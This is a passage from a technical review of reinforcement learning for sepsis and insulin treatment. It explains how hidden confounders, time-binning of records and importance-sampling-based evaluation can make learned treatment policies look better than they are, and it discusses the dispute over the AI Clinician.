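Simulations also let researchers check a policy's estimated performance against its real performance, which is never possible with hospital records. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built a simplified model of sepsis with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator). One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose fluctuate. The simulated doctors could see every variable in the model and treated patients nearly as well as possible.

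Oberst and Sontag generated records for 1,000 patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from them, and learned a treatment policy from the remaining data. They then estimated the policy's performance in three ways. The first was importance sampling. The second used a model of how patients move between states, learned from the same records. The third used that model to simulate what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy.

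*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reviews the experiment and reports that all three estimates were high. When Oberst and Sontag ran the policy on new simulated patients, it performed poorly. One patient had normal vital signs but dangerously low glucose. The policy stopped treatment, and the learned model predicted that the patient would probably recover, because most patients who looked similar, ignoring glucose, did recover.

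Agreement between evaluation methods is therefore weak reassurance if they all use the same incomplete records. Restoring the hidden variables brought the importance sampling estimate on held-out patients closer to the true value. The estimate from the learned model was still too high, which Riachi and colleagues attribute to treatments and conditions that were rare in the data. Recording every confounder would remove only one cause of overestimates.

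### Instruments and proxy measurements

Extra information can sometimes make up for a missing confounder. One example is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, which is something that influences which treatment patients get but is otherwise unrelated to how they fare. A doctor's habits can serve as an instrument if a rota decides which doctor each patient sees.

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the worked example were randomly split between two doctors, 500 to each, and doctor A treats more readily than doctor B.

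| | Patients | Treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 500 | 300 | 124 |
| Doctor B | 500 | 200 | 131 |

Doctor A treated 100 more patients and had seven fewer deaths, so the treatment seems to prevent about seven deaths per 100 patients treated. The true average is 7.5. The estimate is slightly low because it covers only patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, and in this example more of those were mild cases. The analyst still got the direction right without knowing how severe anyone's illness was.

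This depends on assumptions that the analyst cannot fully confirm from the records. The rota must not send sicker patients to one doctor. The doctor must affect survival only through this treatment, which would be false if doctor A also gave antibiotics sooner. The analyst usually also has to assume that doctor B never treats a patient whom doctor A would have left untreated. The difference in vasopressin use between California and Pennsylvania would not work as an instrument, because the Pennsylvania patients needed more organ support, which violates the first assumption.

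Instruments also need a lot of data. A gap of seven deaths between two groups of 500 could easily be chance. Each doctor would need about 15,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Another option is to adjust for *proxy measurements*, recorded signs that partly reflect the hidden confounder. Suppose a nurse writes "looks unwell" for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the note changes the estimated death rates from 33% and 18% to 30.2% and 21.2%. This reduces the bias, but treatment still looks harmful because the note is often wrong about severity.

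Proxy methods therefore use at least two such signs, because the relationship between them helps show how well each reflects the hidden factor. In the version by Li, Han and colleagues, one proxy must be related to the hidden factor but unaffected by the treatment. The other is the patient's previous recorded state and treatment, which must have no direct effect on the first proxy or on the current reward once the full current condition and treatment are known. The proxies must also capture every relevant difference in the hidden factor. Earlier sepsis treatment could easily violate the requirement for the second proxy, for instance if a drug given four hours ago is still working in a way that the patient's current state does not capture. Li, Han and colleagues tested their method in simulations and on a German survey of couples' satisfaction with their relationships, so its value in intensive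 care is unknown.

### Learning for the worst case

Researchers can also accept that the answer is uncertain and look for a policy that does well under the worst explanation of the records. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the equation for the value of an action:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big] + P(\text{not } a \mid s)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

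The first bracket covers the share of cases in which the recorded action was $a$, and uses the average reward $\tilde R$ and the transitions $\tilde T$ observed in the data. The second covers the remaining cases, for which the method assumes the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, followed by the worst possible next state.

The researchers tested the worst-case method on 12 Atari video games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the expert player it learned from. In Pong, the expert hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. With the opponent hidden, central shots looked better to the learner than they were. Standard methods lost almost every point, while the worst-case method won every point. It beat the standard methods in all 12 games and the expert in seven.

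The method requires known limits on the reward and a hidden factor that is drawn afresh at each step. The first condition is easy to meet in medicine, but the second usually fails when the hidden factor is severity, because a patient who is severely ill at noon is usually still severely ill at four o'clock. The worst case is also far worse in a hospital than in most games. In the worked example, the formula assumes for each policy that everyone who actually got the other treatment would have died. This puts deaths at 0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 100% = 66.5% if doctors treat everyone and 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 100% = 59% if they treat nobody, so the method would choose to treat nobody. The real death rate under that policy is 30%, which is within the guaranteed maximum of 59% but higher than the doctors' own rate of 25.5%.

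Pace and colleagues take a milder approach and subtract a penalty from the value of any treatment on which their models disagree. In the HiRID data, hiding all 14 variables lowered the estimated score of a standard cautious method from 68.2 to 59.3, about the score for copying the doctors. With the penalty, the score fell less, from 67.6 to 62.2. These scores accounted for the variables hidden from the learner, but they still came from hospital records, so confounders missing from HiRID could have distorted them.

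### Confounders missing only at the bedside

A research database may include facts that software will not have when it advises a doctor, such as a test result that arrives late or social information that the hospital is not allowed to use. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Developers commonly delete such facts before training, so that the software learns only from information it will have in use. If the deleted facts influenced the doctors' decisions, deleting them creates hidden confounding in a database that had none.

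The remedy is to use the facts for learning but not for advising. Each patient's importance-sampling weight is a product of ratios, one per decision:

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(A_t \mid \text{facts available at the bedside})}{P(A_t \mid \text{all recorded facts})}$$

The numerator is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the doctors' probability of choosing it. In the worked example, suppose the database includes severity but the software doesn't have access to it at the bedside. Deleting the severity column leads to the policy "never treat", under which 30% of patients die. If severity is instead kept in the denominator, the result is "treat everyone", under which 22.5% die, even though neither policy uses severity to choose a treatment.

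Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data with 8,000 patients and five decisions each. As the withheld facts influenced treatment more strongly, policies learned without them got worse, and the confidence intervals for their performance missed the true value far too often. The corrected method's results stayed close to those of a method that had all the facts when choosing treatment.

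In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, the correction made little difference. Knowing the patient's disease subtype at the bedside clearly improved the results, while a cognitive test score and four biomarkers added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues propose running this comparison before deciding which measurements are worth paying for. Their method still assumes that the database contains every confounder, so it does not protect against unrecorded reasons for treatment.

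## Does dividing records into time steps reverse cause and effect?

Researchers can also create confounding in a complete database by grouping records into time bins, which can obscure the order of events. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a state, an action and a next state at regular intervals, but a nurse may check a patient four times in one hour and once in the next. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour bins, the width that the AI Clinician made popular. The practice extends well beyond sepsis. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies of treatment policies learned from health records, 43 of which had converted the data to regular intervals.

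### One patient's morning

In a hypothetical case, a nurse records the mean blood pressure of a patient with sepsis at ten past every hour. At 08:10 it is 58 mm Hg, and at 08:20 the doctor starts norepinephrine.

| Time bin | Blood pressure readings | Average | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 to 08:00 | 74, 72, 68, 62 | 69 | None |
| 08:00 to 12:00 | 58, 66, 70, 74 | 67 | Started at 08:20 |
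| 12:00 to 16:00 | 74, 75, 75, 76 | 75 | Continued |

In the usual setup, the state and the action come from the same bin. The average blood pressure in the second bin is 67, but three of its four readings come from after the doctor started a vasopressor. The software receives this average as the state and starting the drug as the action. Because the guidelines aim for about 65, the doctor seems to have treated a patient who did not need it. Mistaking a consequence of the treatment for the reason for it is called a *look-ahead error*.

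The error can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose 200 patients have low blood pressure at the start of a time step, and doctors randomly choose 100 of them to receive a vasopressor. An analyst then groups the patients by their average blood pressure over the whole time step.

| Average pressure over the bin | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 70 | 7 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
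| Low | 30 | 18 (60%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

The drug cuts deaths from 34% to 25%, mostly by restoring patients' blood pressure. Software that uses the average as the state compares patients within each row, so it finds no benefit in the first row and harm in the second. As in the earlier example of two treatment decisions, adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment hides the benefit.

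The software learns to withhold the drug when pressure is low. At the bedside, it must advise at the start of the bin, when all 200 patients have low pressure, so none of them gets the drug and 34% die.

A test on new patients would not reveal the mistake if the analyst prepared their records in the same way. In the "low" row, the estimated death rate is 50% under the learned policy, compared with 53% under the doctors. In the other row, it is 10% under both. Over all 200 patients, the policy appears to lower the death rate from 29.5% to 28%, but it would actually raise it to 34%.

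### Moving the treatment by one bin

In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found misaligned data in more than 80% of sepsis papers, including their own. Software trained on such data gave inappropriate advice in nearly half of patient states. That proportion doesn't measure how many patients would be harmed, but it is too large to dismiss as a technicality.

Their remedy is to pair the measurements from one bin with the treatment in the next. Sun and Tang's study, which uses this alignment, defines it as follows, where $t_k$ is the time at which bin $k$ begins:

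$$o_k = \text{measurements in } [t_k,\,t_{k+1}), \qquad a_k = \text{treatment in } [t_{k+1},\,t_{k+2})$$

The state may use $o_k$ and earlier bins, but nothing recorded after the treatment period begins. If all 200 patients in the example already had low pressure in the previous bin, the shift would put them in one group, and the software would correctly compare 25% with 34%. The correction requires no new data, so researchers can apply it to databases they have already used.

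### When the doctor reacts quickly

The shift works less well for the invented patient. The software now receives the 04:00 to 08:00 average, 69, as the reason for starting the vasopressor, and the next average, 67, as the result. The doctor again seems to have treated an adequate blood pressure, which then appears to fall, because the reading of 58 that prompted the treatment is now included in the result.

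Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, which intensive care staff adjust according to blood glucose. They took the records of 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV and divided them into bins of one, two, three and four hours, using the shifted alignment. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading had apparently prompted staff to give more insulin within four hours, and 2,049 in which a low reading had apparently prompted them to give less or none.

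In over 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell into the same bin, so the shift reversed their order. Wider bins reversed more of them. Simple arithmetic shows why the problem is so common. If a reading is equally likely to fall at any point in a bin of width $\Delta$, and the response comes $d$ minutes later, the chance that both fall into the same bin is

$$P(\text{same bin}) = 1 - \frac{d}{\Delta} \qquad \text{for } d < \Delta$$

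The median response to high glucose took 14 minutes. A 14-minute response has a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour bin as the reading that prompted it, and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin. The chance falls below half only when bins are shorter than 28 minutes.

The 70% figure applies only to readings that staff acted on, and some of those readings may not have caused the dose change that followed. The reversal can still bring back confounding by indication. The reading of 58 prompted the treatment and is in the database, but the software does not receive it as part of the state.

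Averaging causes two further problems, however the bins are aligned. First, it can hide a dangerous value. If a patient's glucose is 3.2 mmol/L, which is too low, and rises to 7.0 and then 8.1 after staff stop the insulin, the average is a healthy 6.1. Second, it can merge several decisions into one. If a doctor doubles a dose and halves it again an hour later, the software receives a single moderate dose that the doctor never chose.

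### Shorter bins

Sun and Tang tested whether narrower time bins lead to better policies. They trained policies on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into bins of one, two, four and eight hours, and used the same learning method for each. They kept the same 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations but scaled the fluid volumes to the bin length.

Policies trained on four-hour bins and policies trained on one-hour bins are normally tested on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on all four versions of the records. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated its recommended action in each of the four hours. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a score is roughly an estimated survival rate. The clinicians' policy scored 94.1.

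| Bins used for training | Tested on 1-hour bins | 2-hour bins | 4-hour bins | 8-hour bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one- and two-hour bins were the most stable and performed best overall. The four-hour policy tested on one-hour bins has the highest score in the table, but that score is based on unusually few patients. However, the evidence for shorter bins is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for 15 of the 16 scores include the clinicians' score of 94.1, and a second version of the learning method produced a different pattern. To keep the comparison fair, Sun and Tang also had to exclude patients with less than eight hours of data, who may include some of the sickest.

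Shorter bins also make policies harder to test, because each patient's record contains more decisions and fewer patients received care that matches the policy throughout. When Sun and Tang tested each policy with the bin width used to train it, the estimate for eight-hour bins was based on the equivalent of about 306 patients, compared with 48 for one-hour bins, out of more than 2,700 in the test group.

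### Thirty virtual patients

The real survival rate under Sun and Tang's policies is unknown, because nobody has treated patients with them. Frost and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal studies before human trials. It included 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). They used 18 for training, six to choose among versions of the software, and six for the final test.

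They first trained a program to act as the doctor, setting the insulin rate at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They stopped its training early so that its care was competent but left room for improvement. They then prepared records of its decisions in several ways. One version kept the original decision times. Another split every decision into ten-minute steps, so that an infusion left unchanged for an hour counted as six separate decisions. The rest used two-hour or four-hour bins, with the shifted alignment.

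The researchers then trained three standard offline algorithms on each version, with 50 runs apiece. One algorithm copied the simulated doctor, and the other two were designed to improve on the doctor's decisions. When trained on the original decision times, those two clearly beat the doctor at treating the virtual patients. With four-hour bins, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original times. Two-hour bins were less damaging, but they also produced no policy that beat the doctor.

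Testing the policies on stored records, as most studies do, would have hidden the failure. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's expected future reward from the records. On binned records, it predicted rewards 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate when the records kept their original times or were divided into ten-minute steps. The overestimates probably arose because the algorithms and the evaluation relied on the same distorted records.

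Reversed cause and effect is probably only part of the reason for the poor results. Software trained on four-hour bins learns the effects of doses that last four hours, but doses in the simulator lasted at most two hours and often much less. The ten-minute version kept events in order, yet only one algorithm trained on it did better than the doctor, and only modestly. The policies from this version were trained as if a dose could be corrected every ten minutes, so they could choose one that was safe for ten minutes but dangerous for two hours.

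Frost and colleagues did not test unshifted bins, so the experiment also doesn't show that shifting the bins is worse than leaving them alone. Shifting could help and still not be enough. They acknowledge that binning may do more damage in their simulator than in a hospital, because the software had only four inputs for each patient: glucose, insulin rate, time of day and recent carbohydrate intake. If it had dozens of measurements, the others might partly make up for one that binning had blurred.

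### Keeping the original decision times

Frost and colleagues recommend dropping bins and giving the software each decision at the time it was made. For the invented patient, the reason for starting norepinephrine would be the 08:10 reading of 58, and the first result would be the 09:10 reading of 66.

Learning from such data requires a change to the equation for the value of an action. A *semi-Markov* model includes the time $\Delta t$ until the next decision:

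$$Q(s,a) = E\big[\,r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward collected between the two decisions, and $\Delta t$ varies from one decision to the next. With a discount factor of 0.999 per minute, rewards after a 30-minute wait keep 97% of their value, and rewards after a four-hour wait keep 79%. The ordinary equation would apply the same discount to both.

The idea is decades old, and Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted it to stored medical records in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. Their example was warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes. Doctors adjust the dose at clinic visits, which can be days or months apart. In test problems with irregular timing, only the algorithms that accounted for elapsed time found the best policy, and Fatemi and colleagues report similar results with real warfarin data. Because nobody measures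 the blood's clotting level between visits, they had to assume that it changed at a constant rate.

Few other researchers have modelled irregular decision times. In Frost and colleagues' review, only one of the 50 studies did, and it was also on warfarin. Three others, including the studies of heart arteries and cholesterol treatment described earlier, kept irregular visits but treated them as evenly spaced.

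Records rarely show when a doctor considered a change and decided against it. Dividing them into four-hour bins at least counts a bin without a new order as a decision to carry on. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026), a public dataset drawn from MIMIC-IV, solves this problem for insulin by treating every glucose reading as a decision. It labels each decision as maintain, stop or change, based on what happened to the infusion from five minutes before the reading until 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next reading if that came sooner. This produces 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients.

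Frost and Harris trained two algorithms on these decisions, each with and without the adjustment for elapsed time. The measurements and decisions were identical, but the adjustment changed the estimated results for both algorithms, and the best estimated result came from a version that used it. These estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation on the same hospital's records, so they don't show that patients would do better.

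Sepsis is harder because no single measurement guides treatment the way glucose guides insulin. A doctor may give fluid because of blood pressure, a lactate result or the look of the patient's skin, and may consider giving it many times without leaving a record. Researchers would have to choose which moments count as decisions, and a poor choice could bring back some of the distortion they wanted to remove.

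Keeping the original times also lets a model learn from doctors' worry, which Agniel and colleagues found often shows in the gaps between tests. The simulator could not test this because its decision times were random and did not depend on the patient's condition. Accurate times also do not supply missing information, and Frost and Harris warn that what staff notice at the bedside but do not record can still mislead a model trained on their data.

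## Can a new treatment policy be scored on old records?

No hospital can let untested software treat sepsis patients just to test it, so researchers estimate its performance from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. These estimates can be badly wrong even when the database records every confounder and has events in the right order, because very few patients received the care that the software recommends.

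### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's headline score, averages the outcomes of past patients after giving each patient a weight:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\mu(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward, and $T_i$ is the number of treatment decisions in that patient's stay. At decision $t$, the patient was in state $s_{it}$ and received treatment $a_{it}$. The top of the fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment, and the bottom is the doctors' probability. With one decision per patient, the formula is the inverse-probability weighting from the 1,000-patient example.

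Most learned policies recommend one treatment in each state. The top of the fraction is then 1 if the doctor chose that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement anywhere in the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Sepsis stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data averaged 13 decisions, one every four hours. If doctors make the recommended choice half the time, the chance of 13 matches in a row is $(1/2)^{13}$, or 1 in 8,192. The table applies the same arithmetic to a test group of 3,855 patients, the same size as Gottesman and colleagues' group.

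| How often doctors make the recommended choice | Chance of matching all 13 decisions | Expected matches among 3,855 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.012% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.0% | 37 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 212 |
| 90% | 25% | 980 |

In the first row, each matching patient counts as 8,192 people. If only one patient matches, and that patient survives and earns 100 points, the estimate is 8,192 × 100 / 3,855, or about 212, although the maximum score is 100. If nobody matches, the estimate is zero. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but an analyst has only one set of records.

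*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_W = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 and makes it vary much less, but adds some bias. With one matching patient, the estimate is that patient's outcome, however good or bad the policy is. The bias shrinks only as the number of matching patients grows. The AI Clinician's team used this version, and its policy scored 84.5, close to the score for a single patient who survives the full 72 hours. One would expect such a result if a few survivors had nearly all the weight, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

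The team softened the policy, which gives every patient some weight, but patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation still get very little. The 24 alternatives to the recommended treatment share a probability of 1%, so if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended treatment or the alternative given, a patient with one mismatch would count about 1/2,400 as much as a patient with none.

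Analysts can measure the problem with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it falls to 3.9.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues split their sepsis patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and testing it on the rest. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the policy's score. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 time bins instead of 13, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors' choices to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients, who stayed for six bins on average.

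Recent studies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 patients for a policy fitted to the doctors' own choices. It also cites 2024 work by Lee and others with a figure of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. More records do not necessarily help, since the figure was 94 out of 44,894 in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke study discussed in the next section.

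With so few matching patients, the estimate depends heavily on who they are. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' weighted estimates, the policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors scored best, ahead of both the doctors and the learned policy. That estimate gives weight only to patients who received neither treatment during their whole stay, and doctors leave patients untreated when their risk is low.

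Recording severity would not solve this. If the doctors in the 1,000-patient example had treated all 500 severe patients instead of 400, and the database did include severity, the only untreated patients would be 400 mild ones, of whom 40 died. Weighted importance sampling would then estimate a 10% death rate for "never treat", compared with 24.5% under the doctors, but the true rate would be 30%. The method has no untreated severe patients to give extra weight to, so it leaves severe disease out of the estimate without warning.

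The choice of state adds to the uncertainty. Gottesman and colleagues found 26% agreement after regrouping their patients, but only 14% when they used 200 groups instead of 100. An analyst whose test depends on 25 patients has little chance of telling which of these conflicting policies is best.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Within months, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) sharply criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointing to a graph in the developers' own paper. The developers had built 500 versions of their system, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". If the scoring method ranks withholding treatment from every sepsis patient above what doctors do, a high score for the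 AI is little evidence that its policy is good.

They blamed importance sampling. Some patients die despite the best possible care. Their deaths lower the doctors' score but barely lower the score of software that would have treated them differently, because importance sampling gives those patients almost no weight when scoring the software. Software could therefore improve its score by treating the hardest cases differently from how doctors did.

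Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, while the best learned policy's score corresponded to a death rate of roughly 30%. Yet when they checked its advice for one patient, the policy recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65.

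The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), responded a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, because the method discards everyone who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the AI's score was inflated in the same way. The AI recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, and the developers argued that a system biased towards untreated patients would have recommended no drugs at all. They also noted that the doctors' choices were closer to "no drugs" than the AI's were, yet scored lowest of the three.

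This explains the high score for giving no drugs, but it doesn't show that the AI's score is reliable. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still match the treatment given to only a small, unusual group of patients. That had happened to a similar policy in Gottesman and colleagues' experiment.

Komorowski and colleagues had a better answer to the objection that the AI recommends treatments doctors never give. In 513 of the model's 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This gives some protection against wild advice but helps much less with scoring. At 5% per decision, the chance that a patient's care matches the recommendation twice in a row is 1 in 400, and in the other 237 states the recommended treatment was even rarer.

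They also checked their model of how patients change over time by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This match supports the model's accuracy under the doctors' policy, where the data are plentiful, but doesn't establish its accuracy under a different policy.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues used different patients, one-hour bins and their own code, so their experiment was not a replication. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, objected that leaving out patients who received only one treatment, or neither, removes the decision whether to start a drug at all, one of the hardest in medicine. They also thought it unfair to judge a system by one patient's chart. The two sides disagreed less on the central issue than their tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues accepted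 that their estimate and its confidence interval might be biased, called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem, and said the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

### The U-shaped curve

The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was the U-shaped graph of deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy and for two clearly bad policies, random doses and no treatment. All three gave U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

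The cause is the way researchers sort doses into levels. One level is no drug, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the nonzero doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so every level except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the graph. Suppose three policies recommend 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. All three recommendations are far from the dose of a patient who received 1.2 and close to that of a patient who received none. The gap between the recommended and actual doses therefore mostly measures how much of the drug the patient received, and doctors give the largest doses to the patients most likely to die.

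Jeter and colleagues raised the same objection about confounding and also noticed that the curves differed between the two databases. Patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI recommended had nearly double the death rate in MIMIC-III, but no higher death rate in the second database. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test group was much smaller, and that trials had not settled whether giving less fluid is harmful. They also volunteered that the graph averages the gap between given and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

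Dividing doses into levels of equal width would avoid the sorting problem, but nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the sickest. Gottesman and colleagues advise against using such graphs as evidence.

### Methods that do not need a full match

Importance sampling fails on long stays because it needs patients whose whole course of treatment matches the new policy. Other methods model the value of each step separately, as in the earlier example of hospitals A and B. Hospital A had the better opening treatment and hospital B the better follow-up, and combining them gave a predicted survival rate of 88%. Importance sampling could not have produced this estimate, because no patient received the combination and there would be no records to reweight.

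The *direct method* fits a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the expected reward for each treatment in each state, then averages it over the treatments that the new policy would choose. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critical review with experiments on sepsis records, defines the method with a $\hat Q$ learned under the doctors' policy. This in effect assumes that the software makes one decision and doctors make all the later ones. If hospitals A and B were equally large, the direct method would score the combined policy at 83%, because it would include the gain from the better opening but only part of the gain from the better follow-up.

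Fitted Q-evaluation corrects this by assuming that the new policy makes the later decisions too:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

The equation is the same as the one for learning a policy, except that the policy's own choice replaces the best choice. The software starts with a guess for $Q^{\pi}$, calculates the right-hand side for every recorded step, fits a model to the results, and repeats. For the two hospitals, this method would give 88%. Its estimates vary far less than those of importance sampling because it uses every step in the records. But they can be biased, because the model must estimate the value of treatments that doctors seldom gave from few examples, and because the state may leave out something that matters.

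A related approach estimates how patients move from state to state and simulates the new policy. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, its results were steady but far too optimistic. It scored the learned policy at about 70, although a policy under which no patient died would score only about 50, given the usual length of stay.

*Doubly robust* evaluation combines a model with importance sampling. It extends the single-decision formula given earlier to a series of decisions, working backwards from the end of each patient's stay:

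$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the doctors' probability at decision $t$, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's prediction for the state. The bracket is the model's error for this patient. In theory, the estimate is correct with enough data if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are correct. But once a patient's care stops matching the policy, $\rho_t$ is zero and nothing corrects the model from there on. Gottesman and colleagues' weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy above the doctors with a fairly narrow range, but the model's predictions were too high, and this carried over into the estimate. When they used weighted importance sampling without the model, the apparent advantage disappeared.

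### Which method ranks policies best

Developers usually train many versions of a policy and need to choose one. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well each scoring method helps them choose. They used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, so they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, scored them on another 10,000, and compared the resulting ranking with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match. They repeated this ten times.

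| Method | Main source of bias | Variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Wrong model of future reward | Low | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | Too few matching patients | High | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a learned model | Wrong model of how patients change | Low | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | Wrong model, with too few matches to correct it | In between | 0.64 |

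Fitted Q-evaluation clearly performed best of the four methods. The doubly robust method did worse than either of the two methods it combined, and the policy it ranked first was sometimes more than half a point below the best one, on a scale from −1 to 1. All four methods were better at producing a shortlist than at picking a single policy, and their top five usually included at least one nearly optimal policy.

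Fitted Q-evaluation did best, but it is slow because it fits a new series of models for every policy. Tang and Wiens suggest first using weighted importance sampling to narrow the candidate policies, for example from 96 to 24, and then using fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those left. This chose policies about as good as fitted Q-evaluation did alone, with much less computing, except when there were only about 500 patients to test on.

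A method can rank policies well even when its scores are inaccurate. Simulation from a learned model scored almost every policy near zero but still put them in a reasonable order. Such a ranking is enough for choosing between versions of a system, but a hospital also needs to know whether the best version outperforms its own doctors, which the ranking doesn't show.

Conditions in the simulator were also unusually favorable. The state contained everything that affected the patient, and the simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so every treatment appeared often. When Tang and Wiens replaced these doctors with ones who nearly always made the best choice, the selected policies became slightly worse. In Frost and colleagues' diabetes experiment, fitted Q-evaluation on the distorted records greatly overestimated how well the policies worked.

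### When random doses beat doctors

Nobody knows a policy's true value on real records, but some policies are so crude that a sound evaluation method should not rate them above doctors. Luo and colleagues used such policies to test evaluation methods. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using nine measures, three reward definitions and 13 patient groups, with five repeats, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

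The table gives some of the results for a reward based on an early warning score. Policies lose points at every step according to how abnormal the patient's vital signs are, and lose another point if the patient dies, so scores closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
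| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Copying doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (a standard learning method) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

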